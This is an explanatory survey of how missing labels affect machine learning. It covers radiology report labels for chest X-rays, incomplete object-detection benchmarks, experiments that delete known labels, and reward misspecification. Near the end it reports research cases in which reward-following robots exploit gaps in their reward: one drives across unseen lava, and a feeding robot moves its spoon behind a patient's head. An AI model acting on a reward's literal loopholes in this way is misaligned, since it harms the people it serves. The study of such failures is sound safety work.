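Radiologists write a report on nearly every X-ray, so hospitals hold large numbers of images with expert descriptions. Developers turn these reports into labels with a program. The best-known one comes from Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, who used it on 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. It searches the report's "Impression" section, a short summary of the key findings, for phrases that refer to any of 14 observations. Hand-written rules then decide whether each phrase affirms the observation, denies it or leaves it uncertain. The program combines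 the phrases as follows:

- "positive" if at least one phrase affirms the observation
- "uncertain" if none affirms it but at least one is uncertain
- "negative" if the report only denies it
- blank if the report doesn't mention it

In the example report that Irvin and colleagues print, seven of the 14 entries are blank. The labelling program causes few of the blanks, since it found mentions with an average F1 score of 0.95 on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. F1 combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The program also makes other mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) includes a report that the program labelled as pneumonia, although the report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

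MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, has labels of the same kind. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a Large Publicly Available Database of Labeled Chest Radiographs*, ran two labelling programs on the reports and published the totals, from which the share of blanks follows by subtraction:

| Finding | Positive | Negative | Uncertain, or programs disagree | Blank |
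|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 23.3% | 11.9% | 3.0% | 61.8% |
| Pneumonia | 6.9% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 74.1% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 19.8% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 74.7% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 4.1% | 18.6% | 1.0% | 76.3% |
| Fracture | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 97.4% |

Atelectasis and pneumothorax have almost the same share of blanks, but radiologists report atelectasis far more often than they rule it out, and do the reverse for pneumothorax. Masking the blanks is therefore risky. Of the definite labels it would keep, 98% are positive for atelectasis and 82% are negative for pneumothorax, and neither split is close to how common the condition is.

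Researchers have usually counted the blanks as negative. Irvin and colleagues describe their training labels as positive, negative or uncertain. In their table of the training set, atelectasis is 15.6% positive, 15.7% uncertain and 68.7% negative, which adds up to 100%, so the blanks must be among the negatives. They compared five ways of handling the *uncertain* labels and found that the choice mattered for some conditions, but they did not make the same comparison for blanks, which are far more numerous.

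### What a radiologist's silence means

*Boosting the Rule-Out Accuracy of Deep Disease Detection Using Class Weight Modifiers* (Karargyris, Wong and colleagues, 2019) argues that how to interpret a finding's absence from a report depends on what the radiologist would normally have written. Radiologists are trained to report abnormalities, so if a report doesn't mention consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), there probably is none. But they don't have to list everything that is absent, so a report that lacks the phrase "no consolidation" is poor evidence that the patient has it.

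Some models have separate outputs for "consolidation" and "no consolidation". Assume-negative training treats anything a report doesn't mention as negative, so a report that doesn't mention consolidation counts against both outputs, although one of them must be right. Karargyris and colleagues kept most of the penalty for the first output and reduced it for the second. They tested this on about 204,000 images from MIMIC-CXR with three findings, measuring the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In one network, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.80 for "no pneumothorax" and from 0.80 to 0.87 for "no pulmonary edema", while the AUCs for the three positive findings changed by no more than 0.01.

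The researchers concluded that 80–90% of the silent cases are true absences, because weights in that range worked best. That doesn't follow, since the weight that trains the best classifier may differ from the share of true absences, and they tested only on images whose reports were explicit. They directly checked just 150 random images that a program had labelled as normal or without findings, and 6% of these had an abnormality.

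The share of missing labels also depends on how a program extracts them from the report. In this study, only 23% of cases had no label for pneumothorax, compared with 76% in Johnson's labels for the same hospital's X-rays. The two teams selected images differently, but a likely reason for the gap is that Johnson and colleagues took their labels from the short summary whenever a report had one, and routine statements such as "no pneumothorax" often appear only in the longer description.

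Even a radiologist reading the full text may find it hard to say whether a report mentions a condition. Radiologists working on new labels for MIMIC-CXR reports in *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly said that "unmentioned" overlapped with "negative". For example, "Lungs are clear" rules out many diseases without naming them. The team therefore replaced the single list of categories with two questions. Radiologists first rated each condition on a five-step scale from "confidently absent" to "confidently present", then recorded whether the report mentioned it explicitly.

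Some blanks in the older collections are therefore negative findings that the older program's rules missed. Language models are better at detecting them. On 100 reports labelled by three radiologists, the older program's average F1 for negative findings was 0.52 across 13 conditions, while a general-purpose language model given five worked examples reached 0.74. But a better model still cannot recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

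### Reports compared with the images

Finding those omissions requires looking at the X-rays. An early comparison, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), had expert radiologists review 1,000 chest X-ray studies. Labels from the images and from the reports agreed with an F1 of only 69% on whether there was any abnormality, and agreement was apparently lower for specific findings. Many disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as a slightly enlarged heart, which radiologists might mention in a report out of caution but ignore when filling in labels.

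The most detailed figures come from Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*. They used 500 studies from the CheXpert test set that radiologists had labelled twice. Five radiologists had looked at the images without the reports, and their majority vote decided each label. Another radiologist had read only the summary section of each report. Jain and colleagues counted blanks in the report labels as negative:

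| Condition | Present according to the image | Of these, negative or blank in the report | Absent in the image but positive in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened heart and central chest) | 253 | 223 (88%) | 5 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 151 | 101 (67%) | 15 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 (49%) | 31 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 (38%) | 50 |
| Edema | 78 | 26 (33%) | 49 |
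| Support devices, such as tubes | 261 | 53 (20%) | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 (11%) | 65 |

The share of image findings missing from the report labels ranges from 11% to 88%. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements gave clinical reasons for some of them. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, so an enlarged heart is already known and reports often leave it out unless something has changed. Pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, was present in the image but negative in the report only once, though fewer than 50 of the images had one. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) reports that radiologists usually document what is relevant to the immediate clinical context and tend to leave out findings that call for no action.

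Jain and colleagues attribute the largest figure in the table to the labelling instructions. The person reading the reports had to mark only the most specific condition, so a report that mentioned cardiomegaly got a blank for the broader "enlarged cardiomediastinum". But the table shows at most 65 reports positive for cardiomegaly (50 that agreed with the image readers and 15 that did not), so the instruction can account for no more than about 65 of the 223 omissions. Some of the others may be findings that the radiologist described in the body of the report but left out of the summary.

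The last column shows that the image readers also lacked some information. Radiologists writing reports can see earlier X-rays, and a phrase such as "decreased pulmonary edema" records a fading condition that someone looking at a single image might not call present. A mention rate calculated from this table therefore measures agreement with readers who saw the images without the patient's history.

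A report can omit findings without being faulty. The rating guide in *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) treats two reports as equivalent if a physician would make the same decisions after reading either, even if one lists every normal and abnormal finding and the other lists only the key abnormalities. But a labelling program would produce very different labels from the two reports.

### Missing boxes in object detection

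Object detection datasets should be more complete than captions or reports, because annotators are told to draw a box around every object of certain kinds. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) provides new annotations for four of the most widely used datasets. COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday scenes, and KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes. Annotators first marked every point where an object of a given class might be, with three passes over each image to add anything missed. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then voted on what it was.

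When new annotators relabelled images from four datasets, the number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. Some of this increase reflects different labelling rules. For instance, KITTI's original annotators deliberately drew no boxes in "don't care" regions, while the new annotators labelled everything in them.

The number of missing boxes depends on which objects are counted. Across all objects, COCO lacked 16,219 boxes, or 44% of its original total. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, it lacked 2,685, or 7%. For KITTI, the share fell from 57% to 2%. Most of the missing objects are therefore small or ambiguous, much like the objects that captions leave out. Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of label errors in all four datasets, but under the stricter count, badly placed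 boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

Experts checked a sample of images from each collection and found that the original annotations had missed between 11% (Cityscapes) and 42% (KITTI) of visible objects. The new annotations still missed between 4% and 12%. Asking people directly can also produce false agreement. For kitchen objects in COCO, showing annotators a suggested class raised the probability they gave it by about 17 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced that increase to 7 points.

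### Incomplete labels in a test set

Omissions in a test set make a model look worse than it is when it finds the unlabelled objects, and better than it is when it misses them. Suppose a street scene contains ten cars and annotators labelled six. If a detector finds those six and two of the others, the two extra cars count as false detections. Its measured precision (the share of its detections that are correct) is therefore 75%, and its measured recall (the share of the cars that it finds) is 100%. With complete labels, its precision would be 100% and its recall 80%. A second detector that finds only the six labelled cars gets a perfect score on the incomplete test, although it misses four of the ten cars.

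Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on the old and new labels using average precision, a standard score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. On COCO, most scores fell by four or five points. Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, fell from 56.9 to 52.1. The order of the models hardly changed.

KITTI is a clear exception. Three detectors fine-tuned on its original labels fell from scores between 65 and 79 to about 27 on the new labels. Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first, probably because the new labels included boxes for objects that had counted as its false detections.

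Medical models show a similar effect. In *Development of image-based decision support systems*, Nowak, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained models on labels from the X-ray reports of intensive care patients in Bonn. A radiology resident then re-read a set of the test images, 187 of which were usable. The best model's average AUC was 0.81 against labels from the reports and 0.85 against labels from the images. For pulmonary congestion, it rose from 0.75 to 0.84. The models agreed better with the resident than with the kind of reports they had learned from, so they cannot simply have copied every omission. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients and would not reveal a model that gave every patient too low a probability.

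The KITTI and Bonn results suggest different conclusions, and neither isolates the effect of missing training labels. KITTI's fine-tuned detectors may have learned to ignore the kinds of car that its annotators skipped, or they may have failed because those cars are small and hard to see. Counting omissions cannot show which explanation is right, because the unlabelled objects also differ from the labelled ones in size, position and importance. To separate the causes, researchers would need to start with a dataset that has nearly complete labels and remove some of them before training.

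## Experiments that delete known labels

In a deletion experiment, researchers hide some labels in a nearly complete dataset, train a model on the rest, and score it against the full labels of separate test photographs. The full and reduced training sets contain the same photographs, so a difference in score between models trained on each comes from the labels. Researchers also know which blanks mean the object is absent from the photograph, so they can run controls that are impossible on data whose labels were missing from the start.

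Most of these experiments report *mean average precision* (mAP), a score out of 100. For each class, a program sorts the test photographs from the highest to the lowest probability the model gave that class. At each photograph that contains the class, the program calculates what share of the photographs up to that point contain it, then averages these shares. If the only two dog photographs come first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the score for dogs is 83. The mAP is the mean score over all classes. Because it depends only on the order of the photographs, a high mAP does not show that the probabilities are accurate.

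### One label per photograph

Cole and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen "present" label for each training photograph in four collections. An average photograph contains 1.5 of the 20 classes in Pascal VOC, 2.9 of the 80 in MS-COCO, and 1.9 of the 81 in NUS-WIDE, which comes from Flickr. The fourth collection, CUB, contains only birds, each with about 31 of 312 possible attributes.

They compared assume-negative training and down-weighted negatives with two other methods. Label smoothing moves the training targets from 0 and 1 to 0.05 and 0.95, so pushing a blank's probability all the way to zero doesn't reduce the loss. ROLE (regularised online label estimation) keeps a running estimate of every missing label. It trains the classifier and the estimates to match each other, while holding the average number of "present" classes per photograph near an expected value. The researchers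 reasoned that networks fit correct labels faster than arbitrary ones, so the estimates should move towards the true labels.

They also ran a control that removes only the false absences. It keeps the one "present" label and every true absence, and masks the presences that the deletion hid. The mAP scores after training the whole network were:

| Training labels and method | VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
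|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| Control: one presence, all true absences | 87.1 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 21.3 |
| One presence, assume-negative | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| One presence, down-weighted negatives | 86.5 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 20.3 |
| One presence, label smoothing | 86.7 | 66.9 | 44.9 | 17.9 |
| One presence, ROLE | 87.9 | 66.3 | 43.1 | 15.0 |

On COCO, assume-negative training lowered the score by 11.7 points. Based on the control, 5.3 of those points were lost because there were fewer confirmed presences, and the other 6.4 because the hidden presences were marked as absent. For the birds, the same two losses were 10.8 and 2.2 points, so most of the loss came from removing 30 of every 31 presences. The split is approximate, because the control keeps all the absences and only some of the presences, which biases it towards "absent" too.

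Assume-negative training gets only about 2% of COCO's blank labels wrong. An average photograph has 79 blanks, of which 1.9 are for classes that are present. But those errors cover two thirds of all the cases in the collection where a class is present. They also fall mostly on crowded scenes, so clearly visible dogs there can rank below doubtful ones in empty scenes. This may be partly why results suffered more on COCO than on VOC, whose photographs contain fewer classes.

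Masking the unknown labels avoids these errors but can reduce performance even more. When Cole and colleagues gave the model one confirmed presence and one confirmed absence per photograph and masked the other 78 classes, it scored 59.7 on COCO. This was worse than assume-negative training, even though all of the model's labels were correct.

By the end of training on COCO, ROLE had recovered most of the hidden labels in the training photographs, giving those objects a probability near 1, whereas assume-negative training had not. The gains on new photographs were smaller, and on CUB it was the worst method in the table. ROLE improved when the researchers trained only the last layer for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then the whole network, reaching 69.0 on COCO and 51.0 on NUS-WIDE. Simple label smoothing, trained the same way, reached 69.2 and 50.5.

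*Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with three runs per method. On COCO, full labels scored 76.8, the control 71.4 and assume-negative training 64.9, close to the earlier figures. The ranking of the simple fixes was less consistent. Down-weighting scored 67.6 on COCO and smoothing 67.2, whereas down-weighting had been two points behind in the earlier comparison.

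Their own method treats blanks as unknown. It replaces the "absent" penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probability is 0.5. The main benefit comes when the model is confident that an unlabelled object is present. At a probability of 0.9, assume-negative training pushes the model's raw score for the class down with a slope of 0.9, and this push is strongest for the most confident predictions. With the weight that worked best on VOC, the entropy term has a slope of only 0.04, so the prediction stays mostly intact.

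Entropy maximisation scored 89.1 on VOC and 70.7 on COCO. It scored higher than the control on VOC and NUS-WIDE, even though the control had all the true absences. Adding a step that gradually marks the lowest-scoring blanks as absent raised the COCO score to 70.9. Rewarding *certainty* about blanks, a common technique when some examples have full labels and others have none, scored only 32.5 on COCO.

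### Missing boxes in object detection

An object detector examines many candidate regions in each photograph and labels each as an object or background. If annotators did not draw a box around a chair, training counts the regions that cover it as background, which is assume-negative training applied to regions.

Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, removed 30%, 40% or 50% of the boxes from Pascal VOC, always leaving at least one per photograph. They trained Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them. With 30% of the boxes removed, its mAP fell from 81.3 to 76.8. The researchers had expected a much larger drop and concluded that such detectors are "fairly robust to missing annotations".

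The detector still scored unlabelled objects above true background, but lower than before. It reached an mAP of 84 on the training photographs, which suggests it had not memorised the unlabelled objects as background. If it had, it should have missed at least the 30% whose boxes were gone. The gap between the two detectors widened when the researchers raised the score threshold for keeping detections, so they advise tuning the threshold for each class. These results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a constant mention rate lowers all scores without changing their order.

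Two papers from 2020 report less encouraging results. In *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that classifies a dense grid of candidate boxes directly. They also trained a version of Faster R-CNN on the same reduced labels. The table combines their results with those of Wu and colleagues, whose detector is in the top two rows. "Masked" means that training ignored the regions around the deleted boxes, so it never counted those objects as background.

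| Detector | All boxes | 21% removed | 30% removed | 39–40% removed | 50% removed | 65% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.3 | – | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.1 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, deleted objects masked | 81.3 | – | 79.3 | 77.5 | 74.5 | – |
| RetinaNet | 76.8 | 71.6 | – | 67.4 | – | 59.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, hard example mining | 77.8 | 75.1 | – | 71.7 | – | 59.7 |

The type of detector explains part of the disagreement. A two-stage detector trains its proposal stage on a small random sample of background boxes, perhaps 128 out of hundreds of thousands, so it seldom picks one that covers an unlabelled object. RetinaNet trains on every box, and its loss gives extra weight to the boxes it gets most wrong, including those that cover an unlabelled chair that looks just like the labelled ones. With 21% of the labelled boxes removed, RetinaNet lost 5.2 points and the two-stage Faster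 R-CNN lost 2.7.

The share of boxes removed matters at least as much. At 65%, the two-stage detector had lost its advantage. But Zhang and colleagues had trained it with hard example mining, which also concentrates on the worst errors, so a plain Faster R-CNN might have held up better. Even the detector in the 2018 experiments lost 12 points when half the boxes were missing, so "robust" applies only when a smaller share is missing, before performance starts to fall faster.

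Researchers also disagree because they compare their results with different baselines. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, also used Faster R-CNN, but asked how best to distribute a fixed number of boxes across photographs. They either removed a share of the boxes from every photograph or removed whole photographs and left the others fully labeled. On both VOC and COCO, detectors trained on the smaller, fully labeled set performed better. A team with a limited budget would therefore do better to finish labeling each photograph before starting the next, even though a detector trained on partly labeled photographs may still work fairly well.

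Yang and colleagues also hid 10% of the boxes during training and checked whether the detector found those objects just before and just after it trained on each photograph. In one photograph, only a sofa had a label. The detector kept finding two unlabelled monitors and a chair, because it had learned to recognise monitors and chairs from other photographs, but it stopped finding them once it had trained on this one. Over the first five epochs, its detection rate for unlabelled objects across all the photographs still rose, though it stayed below the rate for labelled ones. The detector learned to recognise objects from the labels in other photographs faster than it learned to ignore them from the missing labels.

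All three teams proposed remedies. Wu and colleagues reduce the weight of background regions far from any labelled box, since these may contain unlabelled objects. This raised the score at 30% removal from 76.8 to 78.2. Zhang and colleagues use a loss that treats such a region as a labelled object if the model is more than 50% confident that it contains one. This raised RetinaNet's score from 59.8 to 66.2 at 65% removal, but lowered it by 0.7 points on the complete COCO labels. Yang and colleagues use a positive-unlabelled loss in the proposal stage. On 50-class subsets of OpenImages, where the labels are already incomplete, the Yang and Wu methods each gained about three points.

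### A different treatment for each class

Whether masking or assume-negative training works better depends on how the labels went missing. Ben-Baruch and colleagues showed this by deleting COCO labels in two ways. When they dropped every label, "present" or "absent", with the same probability, masking always worked better. The remaining labels were a random sample, so masking introduced no bias. When they kept the same fixed number of "present" and "absent" labels for every class, assume-negative training worked better. With 1,000 of each, masking uses only 2,000 of COCO's 82,081 training photographs for each class. Also, 89% of classes appear in fewer than 5% of photographs, so treating missing labels as "absent" adds many correct labels and few errors. The exception was "person", which appears in more than half of the photographs and did better with masking.

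Real collections show the same split. OpenImages has many common classes with few labels, such as colours. LVIS labels COCO's photographs with 1,203 classes, most of them specific objects that seldom appear. On OpenImages, the combined method described earlier masks the 200 highest-scoring blanks in each photograph and any class that seems to appear in more than 5% of photographs.

| Treatment of blanks | OpenImages, average over classes | OpenImages, overall | LVIS, average over classes | LVIS, "person" only |
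|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 85.4 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 99.8 |
| Assume-negative | 85.4 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 97.2 |
| Chosen blank by blank | 86.7 | 93.6 | 78.6 | 99.8 |

The overall score accounts for the number of examples in each class, so it shows damage to common classes that the plain average hides. Part of the improvement comes from the loss, which Ben-Baruch and colleagues also changed to emphasise confirmed absences. With that loss and every blank counted as absent, the model scored 86.3 and 92.3 on OpenImages, so the choice of treatment added 0.4 and 1.2 points.

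In the COCO experiment with 1,000 labels of each kind, class frequency can't be inferred from the label counts. The method's temporary model still ranked the 80 classes by frequency, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one. *Can Class-Priors Help Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning?* applies a similar idea to data with one label per photograph. Earlier methods for such data typically filled in blanks as though all classes were equally common. The paper's method, Crisp, instead estimates how common each class is.

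### Deleting the labels that people would omit

Random deletion is easy to simulate, but people don't omit objects at random. Cole and colleagues call their own procedure an oversimplification for this reason. Arroyo, Perona and Cole (2023), in *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, returned to COCO and again kept one label per photograph, but made some objects more likely to keep theirs. The chance rose with an object's size, with its closeness to the centre, or with how often people had spotted that class in a separate annotation exercise. They trained only the last layer of the network:

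| Method | Random | By size | By closeness to centre | By how often people spot the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-negative | 62.3 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Label smoothing | 64.8 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| ROLE | 66.3 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 |

Arroyo and colleagues conclude that random deletion overestimates performance but ranks the methods in roughly the right order. The ranking holds only loosely, since smoothing lost its whole advantage over assume-negative training when size determined which label was kept. Their average drop of 7.3 points for size is also too high because it includes entropy maximisation. For that method, they compared training only the last layer on the biased labels with a published score of 70.7 from training the whole network. Without it, the average drop is 6.5 points.

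When large objects are labeled more often than small ones, a classifier can rank a photograph of a doubtful large dog above one of an obvious small dog. *One Coin Has Two Sides*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this makes learning from the most prominent label fundamentally harder than learning from a random one. But prominent objects are also more typical of their class. The paper's method, PiSA, averages the network's representations of prominent objects into a prototype for each class and uses the prototypes to find unlabeled objects.

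Jin, Wang and colleagues published the most recent comparison, *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, in November 2026. They always kept the most prominent label, which they defined as either the class a trained model was most confident about or the class with the largest labelled area. The table includes their own method, CoST, and the method from *More Reliable Pseudo-labels, Better Performance* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which fills in missing labels with a model's predictions.

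| Method | VOC, most confident | COCO, most confident | NUS-WIDE, most confident | VOC, largest | COCO, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 91.7 | 79.2 | 51.5 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 83.2 | 56.3 | 31.7 | 64.8 | 46.1 |
| Entropy maximisation | 89.0 | 61.4 | 34.8 | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| Predicted labels (2025) | 89.6 | 67.5 | 36.2 | 80.9 | 54.5 |
| PiSA | 90.2 | 67.0 | 35.2 | 86.4 | 54.1 |
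| CoST | 90.4 | 69.8 | 37.1 | 87.1 | 58.4 |

On VOC, training with one well-chosen label per photograph comes within 1.4 points of training with full labels. On COCO, CoST is 9 points behind full labels when the label kept is the most confident one, and 21 points behind when it is the largest object. Entropy maximisation had come within about 6 points of full labels on COCO when labels were deleted at random, though with a slightly different network. Jin and colleagues found that the unlabelled handbags in COCO look different from the labelled ones, so training on prominent handbags does little to help a model recognise a small one under somebody's arm.

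CoST tries to fill this gap with CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well a picture matches a text. After each epoch, the classifier picks the blank it is most confident about in each photograph, say "handbag". CoST keeps that label only if CLIP finds a good enough match between the picture and the phrase "a photo of a handbag". It averages up to 100 of the kept examples per class into a second prototype, then raises the training targets of blanks that resemble this prototype more than they resemble the first.

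The CLIP check made less difference than one would expect from the design. Removing it lowered the COCO score from 69.8 to 68.6 in the most-confident test, but only from 58.8 to 58.7 in the largest-object test, each in a single run. Of the blanks that only the second prototype singled out, 17% were for objects that were present, compared with the 1.5% expected from random picks. Among these blanks, CoST therefore raised the targets of about five absent objects for every present one.

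CLIP may also favor prominent objects, as the annotators did. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that it responds to only about one object in a typical COCO photograph, usually the most prominent. A short adaptation raised the average to 3.4 objects, while the true average is 2.9. CLIP learned from captions, which tend to name the main subject, but what the captions omit may not be the cause, because CLIP was also trained to match each picture to a whole caption rather than identify objects one by one.

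Better handling of blanks can make up for many missing labels. On Visual Genome, a collection with many labels per photograph, Jin and colleagues kept 30%, 50% or 70% of the "present" labels, favouring the more prominent ones. CoST scored 46.7 with 30% of the labels, about the same as ordinary training with 70% (46.5). With 70%, CoST and PiSA both scored 49.6.

All of the single-label comparisons on COCO set aside a fifth of the training photographs, about 16,000, with complete labels, and used them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. A developer with only one label per photograph could not do this, and one with 16,000 completely labelled photographs would probably train on them. The published scores therefore depend on more information than the training labels contain, as they do in the positive-unlabelled benchmarks.

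## Experiments with features that never vary or always accompany the label

Researchers can also leave the labels intact and control what the training examples contain. They can keep an unlabelled feature constant throughout training or make it always accompany the label, and then change the feature in the test. In both designs, several rules fit the training labels equally well, and the test shows which one the model learned.

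### A reward for a world without lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their lava example in a simulation where a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of the number of squares of each terrain on it. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps added lava on 5% of the squares.

No path on a training map crosses lava, so the best path is the same whether the lava weight is −100, 0 or +100. The engineer's written reward didn't penalise lava, so a robot that followed it literally drove across the lava.

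The researchers' method treats the written weights as evidence about the weights the engineer wanted. It assumes that engineers usually write rewards that produce good behaviour *on the training maps*. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, and let φ be the list of average square counts on the paths the robot takes in training under the written reward. Then

probability of w, given the written reward ∝ prior probability of w × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

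The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". w·φ is the reward that the robot's training behaviour would earn if w were what the engineer wanted, and β sets the engineer's assumed skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the engineer could have written. A candidate w therefore gains probability only if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores higher under w than the alternatives would have.

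The lava count is zero in φ and for every alternative in Z(w), so the lava weight drops out of the fraction. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its range of possible values stays the same. The grass weight remains in the fraction, so if the robot went out of its way to avoid grass in training, candidates that reward driving on grass become improbable. The calculation narrows down only the weights that the training maps tested.

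Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the robot's best path under each alternative reward. The researchers tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The second treats the robot's training paths as demonstrations by an expert driver and infers the reward from them, with β acting as the number of demonstrations.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose the calculation leaves three equally likely lava weights, +3, 0 and −3, and a short cut over one lava square saves 2 points of travel. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the short cut, just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst of the sampled weights. At the worst weight, −3, the short cut gains 2 points and loses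 3, so the robot drives around the lava.

In this planning step, picking the worst weights separately at each step worked much better than picking them once for the whole path, probably because a small sample may contain no single set of weights that is worst for every terrain. The choice of reference point also made a large difference. The planner needs one because a reward only has meaning in comparison with another. Using the average square counts from training worked best, and it makes a familiar kind of route the default.

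The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in this simple version. The researchers then tested features that always go together in training, using two sensors that report the same terrain on every training map. On the test maps, one sensor reports lava as grass and the other reports it as the target. A literal robot may head for the lava if the written reward relies on the second sensor. The Bayesian calculation assigns equal probability to rewards based on either sensor, so the cautious robot goes to a square that both sensors report as the target.

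The most realistic version had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, so its score for lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simple version. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target and the reward used only its output. The classifier had to label lava as one of the three, and on a map with several lava squares there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as the target.

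A robot that takes its reward literally therefore ignores an unseen terrain if the formula gives it no weight, and responds to it unpredictably if the formula comes from a fitted model. The Bayesian robot treats the terrain as unknown, but it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, so the researchers think it should eventually ask the engineer questions. The method also needs a description of the training maps and a reward that is a weighted sum of the robot's inputs. If those inputs were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would approximate what the engineer wanted. No human engineers took part in the experiments, and their mistakes may be less regular than the method assumes.

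### A shape that never varied

An ordinary classifier does not keep a range of possible rules, so its response to a new value depends on how it generalises. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted an experiment from cognitive psychology to measure this. A learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. The test object is always a green circle, but the training objects differ:

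| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | Shape during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Never varies |
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Always accompanies the name |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles | Varies among feps only |

In the zero-shot condition, a learner that looks for the simplest rule uses colour and calls the green circle a dax. A learner that compares new objects with remembered ones gives the same answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps.

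The two kinds of learner respond differently to partial exposure. The feps now come in both shapes, which is direct evidence that shape doesn't determine the name, so the rule learner still answers "dax". For the learner that relies on resemblance, the green circle is now as close to the purple circles, which share its shape, as to the green diamonds, which share its colour. This learner therefore guesses between the two names, even though the added examples showed that shape was irrelevant. Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on resemblance by how much accuracy falls from the zero-shot condition to partial exposure.

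Dasgupta and colleagues first tested this with points on a plane, 300 in each class, where only one coordinate determines the class. Logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, did equally well in both conditions. A Gaussian process, which predicts from a point's closeness to the training points, did much worse under partial exposure. Neural networks fell in between, and larger networks behaved more like the Gaussian process. From these and further experiments with text and images, they conclude that standard neural networks rely on resemblance to training examples and learn some features more readily than others.

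In the simple experiment, a feature that never varied in training had little effect when it first changed, as if the model had learned that it was irrelevant. When the feature varied in only one class, networks began to rely on it partly to predict the label. A developer who adds varied examples to only one class may therefore make a classifier less reliable on the combination still missing from training. The strength of the correlation does not predict the damage. Shape and name have a correlation of 0.58 under partial exposure, but other mixtures of the same groups with exactly that correlation led to different behaviour on the test object.

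### Reward models and features that move together

In preference learning, the features of a behaviour often vary together because all the examples come from similar attempts at the same task. Tien and colleagues studied the spoon-feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head. They also studied Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target; Itch Scratching, in which a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm; and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently.

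Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used in place of a human rater. They trained an expert policy on it, made the expert act at random between 0% and 100% of the time to get behaviour of varying quality, and labelled the better of each pair. The 324 recordings in the largest dataset give 52,326 pairs. A small neural network learned a reward from the pairs, and a new policy then trained on the learned reward. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs:

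| Task | Held-out preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | True reward earned with learned reward | True reward earned with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
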